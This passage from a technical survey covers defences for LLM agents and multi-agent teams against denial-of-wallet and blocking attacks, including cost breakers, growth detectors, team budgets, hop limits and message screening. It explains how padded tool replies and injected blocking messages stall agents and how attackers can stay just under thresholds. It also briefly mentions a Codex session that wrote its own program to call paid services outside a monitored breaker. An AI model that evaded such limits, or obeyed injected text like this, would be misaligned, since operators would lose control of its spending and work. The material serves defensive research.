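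A deadline for the whole run ends a runaway loop, but a fast loop can do a lot of damage first. The accounting agent that Churchill described made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute deadline would have allowed about 2,500 calls, costing roughly $8,300. One of the successful attacks on OpenClaw used 190,000 tokens in less than two minutes, so most deadlines would not have stopped it in time.

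A deadline's effect also depends on when the software checks it. The reply to nirgi includes a 30-second deadline that the software checks before each model call, so it can prevent the next call but cannot interrupt one already running.

Timeouts mainly interrupt slow but legitimate work, such as a long series of software tests or a task waiting for a person's approval. An agent may spend almost nothing while it waits, so a timeout can end a run that posed no financial risk.

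### Caps on answer length, and SHIELD

The model service caps answer length, counting only the tokens the model writes in one call. The cap therefore limits attacks that provoke very long reasoning, but not loops of short answers or padded tool replies.

A filter can also try to recognise these attacks before the model starts to write. Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) built a three-stage filter, *SHIELD*, which compares a prompt with known attacks, searches it for known attack strings, and then asks a language model to judge it. If an attack gets through and causes excessive output, SHIELD analyses the prompt and adds it to its collection of known attacks.

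The main comparison used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On attacks written in fluent language, SHIELD scored 100 out of 100, a perplexity filter scored 37, and a language model used as a filter scored 88. The perplexity filter scored slightly higher than SHIELD on one of the four attack types, 95.8 to 95.3, although the paper claims that SHIELD consistently had the highest score.

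These tests have limited relevance to agents because they used single prompts rather than tool results that an agent reads partway through a task. A loop of short answers might never produce the excessive output that makes SHIELD learn from a missed attack. An operator could apply the filter to every page an agent fetches, but running a page through all three stages would take almost 1.8 seconds.

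### Detecting repeated calls

A repeat detector in the agent's software compares each tool call and its result with earlier ones, so it can stop an exact loop long before most turn caps would.

A simple repeat detector misses calls that differ slightly. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a search tool returns padding and mentions more matches on the next page, so the agent requests page 2, then page 3, and so on, never making the same call twice. The versions of this attack that change the padding's format or pass the agent between tools would probably evade such a detector too, but the paper did not test one.

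Exact repetition can also be legitimate. An agent waiting for a program to build may ask for its status ten times and get the same answer nine times. The software can allow for this by exempting status checks from the limit or spacing them further apart, though an attacker who controls an exempt tool could use it to keep the agent in a loop.

### Four gates before the next call

Zhang and colleagues combined a token budget, a growth detector, a cap on tool use and a cost breaker. The host checks these four gates after a tool replies and before it sends the updated history to the model. It needs no special access to the provider's systems, and the checks themselves take a few millionths of a second. The paper tested three groups of settings:

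| Gate | What it counts | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token budget | Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| | Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth detector | Tokens added since the last call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| | Tokens added, relative to the first call | 2× | 3× | 10× |
| Tool-use cap | Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
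| | Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost breaker | Cost at list prices | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth detector uses the size of the model's input. If $p_t$ is the number of input tokens in call $t$, then $\Delta p_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$ is the number added since the previous call. With the moderate settings, the gate stops the run when

$$\Delta p_t > 10{,}000 \quad\text{or}\quad \left(\frac{\Delta p_t}{p_1} > 3 \;\text{ and }\; \Delta p_t > 2{,}000\right).$$

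The second condition catches replies that are large relative to the original request. If a search result adds 5,000 tokens and the first call had 1,500, the ratio is 3.3 and the gate stops the run. If the first call had 4,000 tokens, the ratio is 1.25 and the run continues. The growth detector can therefore act on the first padded reply, but it misses attacks that add text slowly or make many small calls.

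The token budget stops slow growth once the total is large enough, but it also stops ordinary long tasks. If the session budget covers the input of all calls together, an agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per call exceeds the moderate budget on its ninth call and the relaxed one on its nineteenth. At that rate, a legitimate task of 25 calls would exceed all three budgets.

The cost breaker covers both input and output, so it can end almost any attack that runs up metered charges. It does little against a cheap stall, such as a refusal or a short message repeated a few times. The right threshold depends on the model. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for uncached input, $0.10 pays for only 12,500 tokens, so the moderate setting would stop many ordinary runs almost immediately. Operators would need to base their thresholds on the cost of their own successful runs.

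The breaker acts between calls, so it cannot prevent the call that crosses the threshold. If the threshold is $B$ and the last call costs $c$, the total can approach $B + c$. The excess is tiny for a short call on a cheap model, but a million tokens of uncached input on Fable 5.2 would add $8. The host could avoid most of this excess by estimating the next call's cost, and a cap on answer length would limit the output cost it has to allow for.

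A breaker also counts only the charges it monitors. The Codex session that wrote its own program to call paid services would have bypassed a breaker that tracked only the agent's model calls.

### Tests on recorded and live attacks

Zhang and colleagues first tested the gates on records of 41 attacks that had continued over several turns, noting the turn at which a gate would have ended each run. The gates would have stopped all 41 attacks under each group of settings. Because these were recordings, neither the agent nor the attacker could respond to the gates, and the test could not show whether the user's task could still have been completed.

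The growth detector acted first in 40 of the 41 cases and the token budget in the other. Without the growth detector, four types of attack that it had stopped on the second turn lasted until the fourth, fifth or sixth. A fifth type, which began with small replies, lasted until the fifth turn instead of the third. For these five types, the loss before the stop rose by a factor of 4 to 15. Removing any one of the other gates did not change when these attacks stopped.

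A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens, stopped all six types of attack and caused no false alarms in the paper's harmless runs. It acted after 26% of the attack had gone through, whereas the growth detector acted after 5%. An operator who wants a rule that is easy to explain and check might accept the delay.

The other gates matter more when the attacker knows the thresholds. The researchers constructed seven sequences of calls, most of them designed to avoid the growth detector. In one, each reply added 9,999 tokens, one fewer than would trigger the detector, and the token budget stopped it on the third turn. The tool-use cap stopped the slow and many-tool sequences, and the cost breaker stopped one with very long outputs. None cost more than $0.105 with the moderate settings. The researchers also evaluated these sequences on paper, without a live agent.

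Live tests ran five attack types on five combinations of provider and model, for 25 attack sessions. The gates stopped 23 before the next model call. The other two, both on Groq, never reached the gates because a size limit further along rejected the request first. In a separate setup with a Mistral model, the gates stopped all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. Each harmless task had only four steps, so this test is weak evidence about longer tasks.

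### The price for legitimate work

The growth detector rarely interrupted short tasks. With the moderate settings, it raised two false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs, or 0.19%. Both runs began with a small first call, which made ordinary growth look large by comparison. Setting a minimum for the first-call figure removed both alarms but let slightly more of each attack through.

The 1,050 runs come from only 210 prompts, each run on five combinations of provider and model, with simulated tool replies and at most eight turns. The false-alarm rate covers only the growth detector, not all four gates together.

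Longer tasks fared much worse. The researchers ran 20 workflows, such as debugging and policy review, three times each, with eight to 12 steps per run. The moderate tool-use cap allows only five consecutive turns with tool calls, so it inevitably interrupted all 60 runs at the sixth turn. This shows how easily a limit chosen to stop attacks can rule out ordinary work.

Zhang and colleagues then made the cap on consecutive turns depend on how fast the retained history was growing. The new cap interrupted none of the 60 runs, though the cost breaker still stopped seven. This result may be too favourable because the researchers had used the same workflows to design the new cap. On 12 new workflows, which also had a more flexible budget, the gates interrupted none and the agent finished nine.

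The new cap and the other gates together also stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The growth detector and the token budget stopped every one first, so the result is little evidence of how well the cap itself works. Only the old, fixed cap was tested against the slow attacks that need a cap on tool use. The new cap relaxes when growth is low, so it might let those attacks continue until they reach the token budget or the cost breaker.

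### Would checked milestones save the work?

A flexible budget could release more money when the agent makes real progress. Zhang and colleagues compared such a budget with a fixed $0.10 budget on 24 harmless workflows, running each workflow once under each policy on Mistral Small 4 with the other three gates switched off. Every workflow had ten milestones, and the flexible budget rose from $0.10 to $0.13 after the seventh and to $0.16 after the tenth.

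The host checked the milestones itself and ignored any claim of progress from the model or a tool. Xu and colleagues proposed a similar independent progress check against false signals, but here the check controlled the budget and did not decide when the task was complete.

The agent finished 22 of the 24 tasks with the flexible budget and 13 with the fixed one. Two tasks failed under each policy because of tool errors. The cost breaker stopped the other nine fixed-budget runs, each after the agent had reached nine of the ten milestones.

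The flexible policy checked milestones but also allowed more spending, so the result does not show that the checks helped. Its runs cost $0.113 on average, which is more than the fixed budget. A fixed budget of $0.16 without milestone checks might have let as many tasks finish, but the study did not test that.

The order of the runs also suggests that money made much of the difference. The breaker stopped eight of the 12 fixed-budget runs that came first in their pair, but only one of the 12 that came second. The later runs could reuse more cached text, about 43% of their input compared with 15% for the earlier runs, which probably made them cheap enough to finish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to the milestones because of the higher budget, the order and the caching.

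Milestones might still limit spending under attack. An agent caught in a loop would probably never reach the seventh milestone, so it could spend only about $0.10, while a fixed budget would let it spend the full $0.16. The comparison included no attacks, so this advantage is untested.

The gates also conflict in these workflows. Each packet of text the agent read had 18,000 tokens, well above the moderate growth threshold of 10,000. If the growth detector had been on, it would probably have stopped every run after the first packet. The rate of two false alarms in 1,050 runs is therefore unlikely to hold for agents that read long documents.

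### Attacks against limits

The table shows whether each limit stops each of the main attacks, assuming the operator has set a reasonable threshold. "Ends" means the limit stops the attack, "late" means it usually acts only after much of the damage is done, and "misses" means the attack can continue. T marks a result supported by testing, including on recorded or constructed runs, and I marks an inference from how the limit works.

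| Attack | Turn cap | Timeout | Answer cap | Token budget | Repeat detector | Growth detector | Cost breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls in a loop | Ends, I | Late, I | Misses, I | Ends, I | Ends, I | Misses, I | Ends, I |
| False signals or circular tools | Ends, I | Late, I | Misses, I | Ends, I | Misses, I | Misses, I | Ends, I |
| Very long answer in one call | Misses, I | Ends, I | Ends, T | Misses, I | Misses, I | Misses, I | Late, T |
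| Large padded tool replies | Ends, I | Late, I | Misses, I | Ends, T | Misses, I | Ends, T | Ends, T |
| Padding below the growth threshold | Ends, T | Late, I | Misses, I | Ends, T | Misses, I | Misses, T | Ends, T |
| Blocking message that agents repeat | Ends, I | Late, I | Misses, I | Late, I | Ends, I | Misses, I | Late, I |
| Refusal | Misses, I | Misses, I | Misses, I | Misses, I | Misses, I | Misses, I | Misses, I |

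Most of the tested entries come from *Persistent Billable State* and concern padded tool replies. The result for the answer cap comes from Li and colleagues, who tested two caps on a model service and found that only the lower one worked. There is least evidence on the attacks that look most like ordinary work. LoopTrap measured how far false signals could prolong a run but did not test which of these limits would have ended it.

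No single limit stops every attack. A turn cap and a cost breaker stop most loops, and an answer cap or a timeout stops a single very long call. A growth detector mainly reduces the loss when replies are large. Refusals need a different kind of control because the run has already stopped and there is no excess usage to count.

### When the attacker only wants a halt

All these limits protect the operator's money by ending the run, which may also be what an attacker wants. Kelly and colleagues noticed the same weakness in timeouts and rate limits for serverless applications.

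A tighter limit makes it easier for an attacker to halt a task. Suppose a task normally takes $T$ calls and the operator sets the cap at $mT$. An attacker can then stop the task by multiplying the number of calls by more than $m$. LoopTrap's fixed texts multiplied steps by 2.33 on average, so a cap at twice the normal length would have stopped many of those runs before the agent could answer. Its adapted texts averaged 3.57, so a cap at five times the normal length would have let more of the delayed agents finish.

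In the earlier example with retained history, raising the cap from five calls to 25 would allow 17.5 times the input. If the attack causes an endless loop, the higher cap increases the wasted input and the task still fails.

The best limit depends on whether a runaway agent or an interrupted task would cost more. An operator who runs thousands of cheap, repeatable tasks can use tight limits and accept some failures. If one late report would cost more than a day of model use, a looser limit makes sense, perhaps with an alert well before the run reaches it so that a person can check the log.

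The nine runs that the fixed budget interrupted were not under attack, and their agents had already completed nine of ten milestones. If a task normally finishes just under its budget, an attacker might be able to leave it unfinished by adding a few hundred tokens of padding that are resent on every later call.

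## How can limits cover a whole team, and how does work restart?

A cap on each agent does not cap the team, because agents can start other agents. Suppose a developer allows every agent 25 model calls and lets it start three helpers, down to three levels below the first agent. The team can then have

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$$

agents, which may make $40 \times 25 = 1{,}000$ calls without any of them exceeding its cap. In general, if each agent starts $b$ helpers over $d$ levels, the team has

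$$\frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

agents. One more level would bring the example to 121 agents and 3,025 calls. An agent near its cap can also hand the rest of its work to a new helper, whose count starts at zero.

Based on the earlier example, the input for forty 25-call runs on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $112 without caching or about $13 with it. An operator who thinks of the limit as "25 calls" may not expect either total.

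### One budget for the whole tree

The obvious remedy is a single budget for the task that covers every agent working on it. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, motivate the idea with an account of a four-agent research team in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, which cost $47,000, or about $178 an hour. The account is second-hand and gives no token counts. A cap on the number of helpers would not have prevented the loop, since it needed only two agents.

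Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. All eight had iteration limits and timeouts, but none ensured that the combined budgets of delegated agents stayed within the original budget.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a precise version of that rule. If agent $A$ has budget $B_A$, spends $c_A$ itself and gives its helpers budgets $B_1, \dots, B_k$, then

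$$c_A + B_1 + \cdots + B_k \le B_A.$$

If every agent obeys this rule, the whole tree stays within the first agent's budget. The proof starts with the agents that have no helpers and works upwards. Each of these agents spends no more than its own budget, so an agent one level up and its helpers together spend no more than $B_A$, and the same argument applies at every level up to the top. Retries draw on the same budget, so the bound still holds. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* also describes how software can check the planned budgets before the first model call.

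The 40-agent team could work within 200 calls under this rule. The first agent keeps 20 and gives 60 to each of its three helpers. Each helper keeps 15 and gives 15 to each of its own three, and each of those keeps six and gives three to each agent at the bottom. The sum is

$$20 + 3\cdot15 + 9\cdot6 + 27\cdot3 = 200.$$

Three calls may be too few for useful work, so a fixed total also discourages deep delegation.

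The rule still depends on correct software. In *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for connecting agents, a parent agent that hands work to a child agent also transfers part of its allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let a parent increase its own allowance. The next version fixed this.

Ye and Tan tested their budgets on a team of three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The allocations never exceeded the team's total. But one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the software stopped it, because the software counts a call's tokens only after the call ends. Their claim of no violations therefore applies only to how the budget was divided among the agents.

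### When several agents check the balance at once

Khan also reproduced the delegation fault from the catalogue, in which agents check a shared balance before any of them has paid. The test used three helpers based on Claude Haiku 4.5, started at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent:

| Arrangement | Budget | Helpers that ran | Spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
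| Shared, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared, with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Split equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Split equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, the team overspent in all 30 trials. The trials were nearly identical repeats, so they show how overspending can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it happens in practice.

A lock lets only one helper at a time check the balance and reserve money. The helpers shared 60 units, and each needed to reserve 31 to be safe, so the first reservation left 29, too few for a second, even though 60 units would have paid for two calls. An equal split gave each helper 20 units, so none could start. A cautious estimate prevents overspending but can leave agents idle while there is money to run them. In the report team, the writer would then receive no notes even though nobody had attacked the researcher.

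### How one blocked agent can spend everyone's share

A common pool creates a new risk that one agent will use up the calls the others need. If the report team has 100 calls and no limits on individual agents, a looping researcher can use all of them, and the writer and reviewer never start. Separate caps would stop the researcher earlier but leave the team's total unbounded.

The two limits work better together. With a team budget of 100 calls and a ceiling of 40 for any one agent, a looping researcher leaves 60 calls for the others. They can use those calls only if another agent can supply the missing notes, so the budget should also leave enough calls for a replacement.

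Ye and Tan hold back 10% to 15% of the budget as a reserve and return whatever finished agents did not use to a common pool. If agent $j$ received $b_j$ and spent $c_j$, the amount available to the remaining agents is

$$B_{\text{reserve}} + \sum_{j \text{ finished}} (b_j - c_j).$$

This helps an agent with an unexpectedly hard task. It also helps an attacker, because an agent that never finishes can keep claiming what the others saved. Capping how much any agent can draw from the pool would limit the damage. Ye and Tan did not test the scheme under attack.

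A limit on rounds can cover a pair of agents that pass work back and forth. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, one agent wrote code and a second tested it, on 70 problems. One version allowed three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and the other allowed six rounds with no token limit. The stricter version used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the other. It solved 53% of the problems and the other solved 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents in the stricter version also received regular updates on their remaining budget, so the caps alone may not explain the lower token use.

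### Hop limits in older networks

A budget limits how much a circulating message can cost, but the message can keep agents busy until the budget is spent. A hop limit ends the circulation directly, because the software drops a message once agents have passed it on a set number of times.

Computer networks have long used such limits. The 1981 standard for the Internet Protocol, RFC 791, gives each packet a number called its "time to live". Each router reduces this number by at least one and discards the packet if the number reaches zero. In IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, the same field is called the hop limit.

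The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls, uses a field called Max-Forwards to limit how many times a request can be forwarded. Its 2002 standard, RFC 3261, recommends a starting value of 70, chosen to be high enough for any network without loops. When the count runs out, the server returns the error "Too Many Hops", so the sender learns why the call failed. An agent framework should also return an error, since an operator could mistake a silently dropped message for a stalled agent.

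Email uses a running count instead of a countdown. Each mail server adds a "Received" line to the message, and a server can reject a message with too many of these lines. RFC 5321, the 2008 standard for sending mail, advises a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines.

A hop limit does not control how many copies a message produces. A SIP server may forward one request to several destinations. If every copy split in two at each of 70 hops, there would be $2^{70}$ copies, all within the limit. RFC 5393 addressed this in 2008 by requiring servers that split requests to check for loops. It also limited how many copies of a request can be active at once. Each server divides its share of that limit among the copies it sends, much as a parent agent divides its budget among helpers.

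### The count has to follow the reply

In March 2024, Yepeng Pan and Christian Rossow of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, described an attack called Loop DoS. The attacker sends a server one message with another server's address forged as the sender. The first server replies to the second with an error message, the second replies with its own, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. Pan and Rossow estimated that about 300,000 internet hosts were vulnerable.

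The time-to-live field does not stop this loop, because each reply is a new packet with a new count. Agents pose the same problem because they usually write a new message rather than forward the one they received. If the framework starts a new count for each message, the count never runs out.

The framework therefore has to carry the count from an agent's input to its output. It should store the count outside the text, where neither the model nor an attacker can reset it. It must also count a hop when an agent writes again without receiving anything new. Otherwise, a message that sustains itself through the agent's own history, as in CORBA, could continue without using up its allowance.

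It is less clear which count an output should inherit, because an agent's context may contain dozens of messages with different counts. Using the highest count is safe, but a long-running team will eventually reach the limit during ordinary work. Using the latest message's count avoids that problem but lets an old instruction in the context start again with a low count.

In the report team, a report that needs no revision takes four hops, from the planner through the researcher, writer and reviewer and back to the planner. Each revision adds three hops, so a limit of ten allows two revisions. A blocking message that enters through the researcher needs only three hops to reach everyone else. Any hop limit high enough for the team to finish a report therefore also lets the message reach every agent, so in a small team the limit only shortens the stall.

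### Forwarding each message once

Single forwarding limits the number of copies. The framework gives each piece of work an identifier and attaches it to every message that results from that work. It records which agents have passed the identifier on and blocks them from doing so again.

Suppose each of ten agents forwards every copy of a message it receives to the other nine. With a hop limit of three, one message can produce $9 + 81 + 729 = 819$ deliveries. If each agent may send a message with a given identifier to the others only once, the maximum is $10 \times 9 = 90$.

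The rule also reduces how much a blocking message gains from being repeated. In the earlier six-agent chain with 90% obedience, it lowers the chance that the message reaches the far end from 0.95 back to 0.59. The rule helps less when all agents write to each other, because an agent in a team of ten may still receive one copy from each of the other nine.

A strict version would stop the report team from working, because its reviewer needs to return weak drafts. The framework could issue a new identifier for each revision, up to a fixed number. If agents could request new identifiers freely, a blocked agent could do so too.

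A fingerprint of the text is a poor substitute for an assigned identifier, which stays the same however the agents word their messages. An ordinary fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the text. Changing one character changes the code, so a hash would catch an exact copy but not a paraphrase. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about false claims, which an agent can restate in other words or rely on without mentioning. A program that measures similarity in meaning could catch more paraphrases, but it could also mistake two drafts of the same report for repeats.

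Agent protocols have a place to store this information but do not clearly require it. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. In version 0.3, from the same year, a message has identifiers for itself, its task and its conversation. It also has an optional field for extra data, but no hop count. The sender creates the message identifier, so a reply normally gets a new one. Developers could put a hop count in the optional field, but it would work only if every agent's software updated and enforced it.

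*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes authorization tokens that an agent can pass to a helper only with equal or narrower permissions, including a limit on further delegation. Such a token could stop the 40-agent tree from growing another level, but it would not stop two existing agents from writing to each other.

### Screening the messages between agents

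Limits based on counts and budgets don't depend on what a message contains, so they take effect only after some resources have been wasted. Several research teams have built systems meant to recognise harmful messages before they spread, but designed and tested them mainly against false or malicious content.

Xie and colleagues placed a screening layer between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes supported claims and returns contradicted ones to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite. Depending on the setting, the layer either checks uncertain claims against outside evidence or forwards them with a warning. A cap on rewrites keeps the correction itself from becoming a loop. If the sender still repeats a contradicted claim, the layer removes that claim and delivers the rest.

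They planted one false claim in teams built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The averages across the tests were:

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Screening, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Screening, balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Screening, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
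| AGrail, a check on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

AGrail and the rules on the order of agents usually kept the false claim out but seldom left a usable result, so they would fail against an attacker who wants to stop the work. Their average token counts also understate the tokens needed per usable result, because they cover only successful runs. If failed runs used as many tokens as successful ones, AGrail would need about 180,000 tokens per usable result, compared with about 62,000 for strict screening.

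Protection was weaker than average in some cases. With LangGraph on the fast setting, for example, only 58% of runs stayed free of a false claim presented as company policy. Screening also takes time, from 150 seconds per usable result on the fast setting to 218 on the strict one.

Xie and colleagues did not test a blocking message, which may contain only an instruction to repeat it and no claim to check. The layer might treat that instruction as a departure from the task and return the message for rewriting, but a blocked agent would probably send the same text again until it ran out of rewrites. Screening could then stop the message from spreading but leave the next agent with little or no input.

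An attacker may also be able to slow the screening layer. If a check then timed out, the system would have to either let the action through or halt the work, the same dilemma that Zhou and colleagues found with guardrails in *From Shield to Target*.

### Replacing an agent or cleaning its messages

Isolation cuts a suspicious agent off from the team. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing only the first compromised agent may not be enough, because agents that have already accepted the attacker's content keep spreading it. In the paper's tests, when the defence treated only the original attackers, attacks succeeded 11% more often by the third round with poisoned memories and 30% more often with misused tools.

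INFA-GUARD uses a neural network to classify agents as attackers, infected or clean from their messages and their positions in the team. It replaces attackers with copies of clean agents and uses a language model to correct infected agents' replies. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the share of agents behaving wrongly from 59% to 23% on one set of questions with misleading content, from 68% to 2% for tool misuse and from 38% to 6% for poisoned memories. With the larger model Qwen3-235B, a rival defence did better on tool misuse, at 0.3% compared with 3.7%, although the paper claims that INFA-GUARD had the lowest rate in every setting.

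Replacing an agent with a copy of a colleague works when agents have interchangeable jobs. On the question-answering tests, a majority vote decided the team's answer, so an extra copy of a good agent could help. In the report team, a copy of the writer put in the researcher's place would have the writer's role and tools, so nobody would do the research.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) screens messages instead of removing agents. It estimates how a message would change the state of the whole team and compares the result with patterns from normal runs. It blocks suspicious messages from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, it deletes the message and has the sender write another.

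Averaged over four kinds of attack, SAIGuard reduced the success rate from 35% to 5% and raised the team's accuracy from 64% to 90%. Two of the defences that isolate agents reached about 80% accuracy, so isolation was better than no defence. Shi and colleagues argue, however, that isolation cuts off information the team needs, especially when the isolated agent is central. The results don't separate the effect of this lost information from differences in detection, because more attacks also got past the isolating defences.

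SAIGuard was tested against misleading prompts, tool misuse, poisoned memories and altered messages, but neither it nor INFA-GUARD was tested on blocking. A detector of unusual communication might easily detect agents repeating a message, but asking a blocked agent to write again would probably produce another copy. INFA-GUARD has to observe at least one round of messages before it can act. In the CORBA tests where every agent could write to every other, the attack peaked in fewer than two turns on average, so INFA-GUARD might have to repair a blocked team instead of preventing the block.

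After isolating an agent, the operator must also decide what to do with its finished work. The researcher may have written nine sound notes before opening the poisoned page. Discarding all its notes would waste those nine, but keeping everything may preserve the injected text. Xie and colleagues' record of individual claims could help separate the sound notes from the injected text, but the main results of these three studies do not measure how much sound work a defence loses.

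### Restarting without repeating the stall

To recover, the operator has to stop the team, find where the text entered, remove it from every history and restart from a checkpoint.

The whole team should stop together, because if the operator restarts the writer while a blocked researcher is still running, the researcher can send the message again. The software should also cancel scheduled jobs and hold undelivered messages, but keep the logs, which the operator needs for the next step.

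To find the entry point, the operator works backwards from the first abnormal message to what the agent had read before writing it. Xie and colleagues' system can replay old message logs and trace a claim from agent to agent, even if the system was not running during the attack. The identifiers that the framework assigns would let the operator trace a blocking message in the same way. The message log alone may not be enough, because the source could be a web page or a memory file that never appeared in a message.

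The operator has to remove more than the injection's original text, because copies may remain in summaries, shared notes, memory files and saved checkpoints, and an agent may have rewritten the instruction in its own words. The operator also needs to block the source, or the next search may fetch it again. Deleting everything written after the entry point is the safest method, but it deletes any sound work done since.

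Suppose the team saves a checkpoint every ten calls, the researcher opens the poisoned page on call 12, and the operator notices the stall on call 40. The checkpoints from calls 20, 30 and 40 all contain the injected text. Restarting from call 10 means repeating up to 30 calls, but restarting from call 40 gives the models the same history that stalled them, so they will probably stall again. Clearing only the researcher's history is not enough either, because the writer or the reviewer may have a copy of the injected text and send it back.

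Recovery takes much less work when the problem is detected early. Xie and colleagues corrected a false claim in one team at three different points. The claim had affected an average of 1.0 round of work by the second step, 2.9 by the fourth and 3.9 by the sixth. These figures measure how much affected text had accumulated, not how often the correction succeeded.

A restarted task should draw on what remains of the original budget. If the software restarts a task automatically and grants a new $10 each time, an attack that survives five restarts can cost $60.

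Returning unused money to the budget is also risky while an operation may still be running. In an example from Zhu and Wang, two agents each have permission for one paid operation. The second agent uses its permission. The first sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats that agent as failed and returns its permission to the pool. The second agent uses the returned permission, and then the first agent's request goes through, so the team has run three paid operations with permission for two.

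Their solution keeps the money reserved until a trusted record shows whether the operation took place. Each operation also has a fixed identifier, so a retry after a crash counts as the same operation. They proved that the budget holds under stated assumptions and tested the software with simulated crashes, repeated messages and late replies, but not with live language models. However, an attacker who controls a slow tool could leave many operations unresolved, and the money reserved for them would not be available for the restart.
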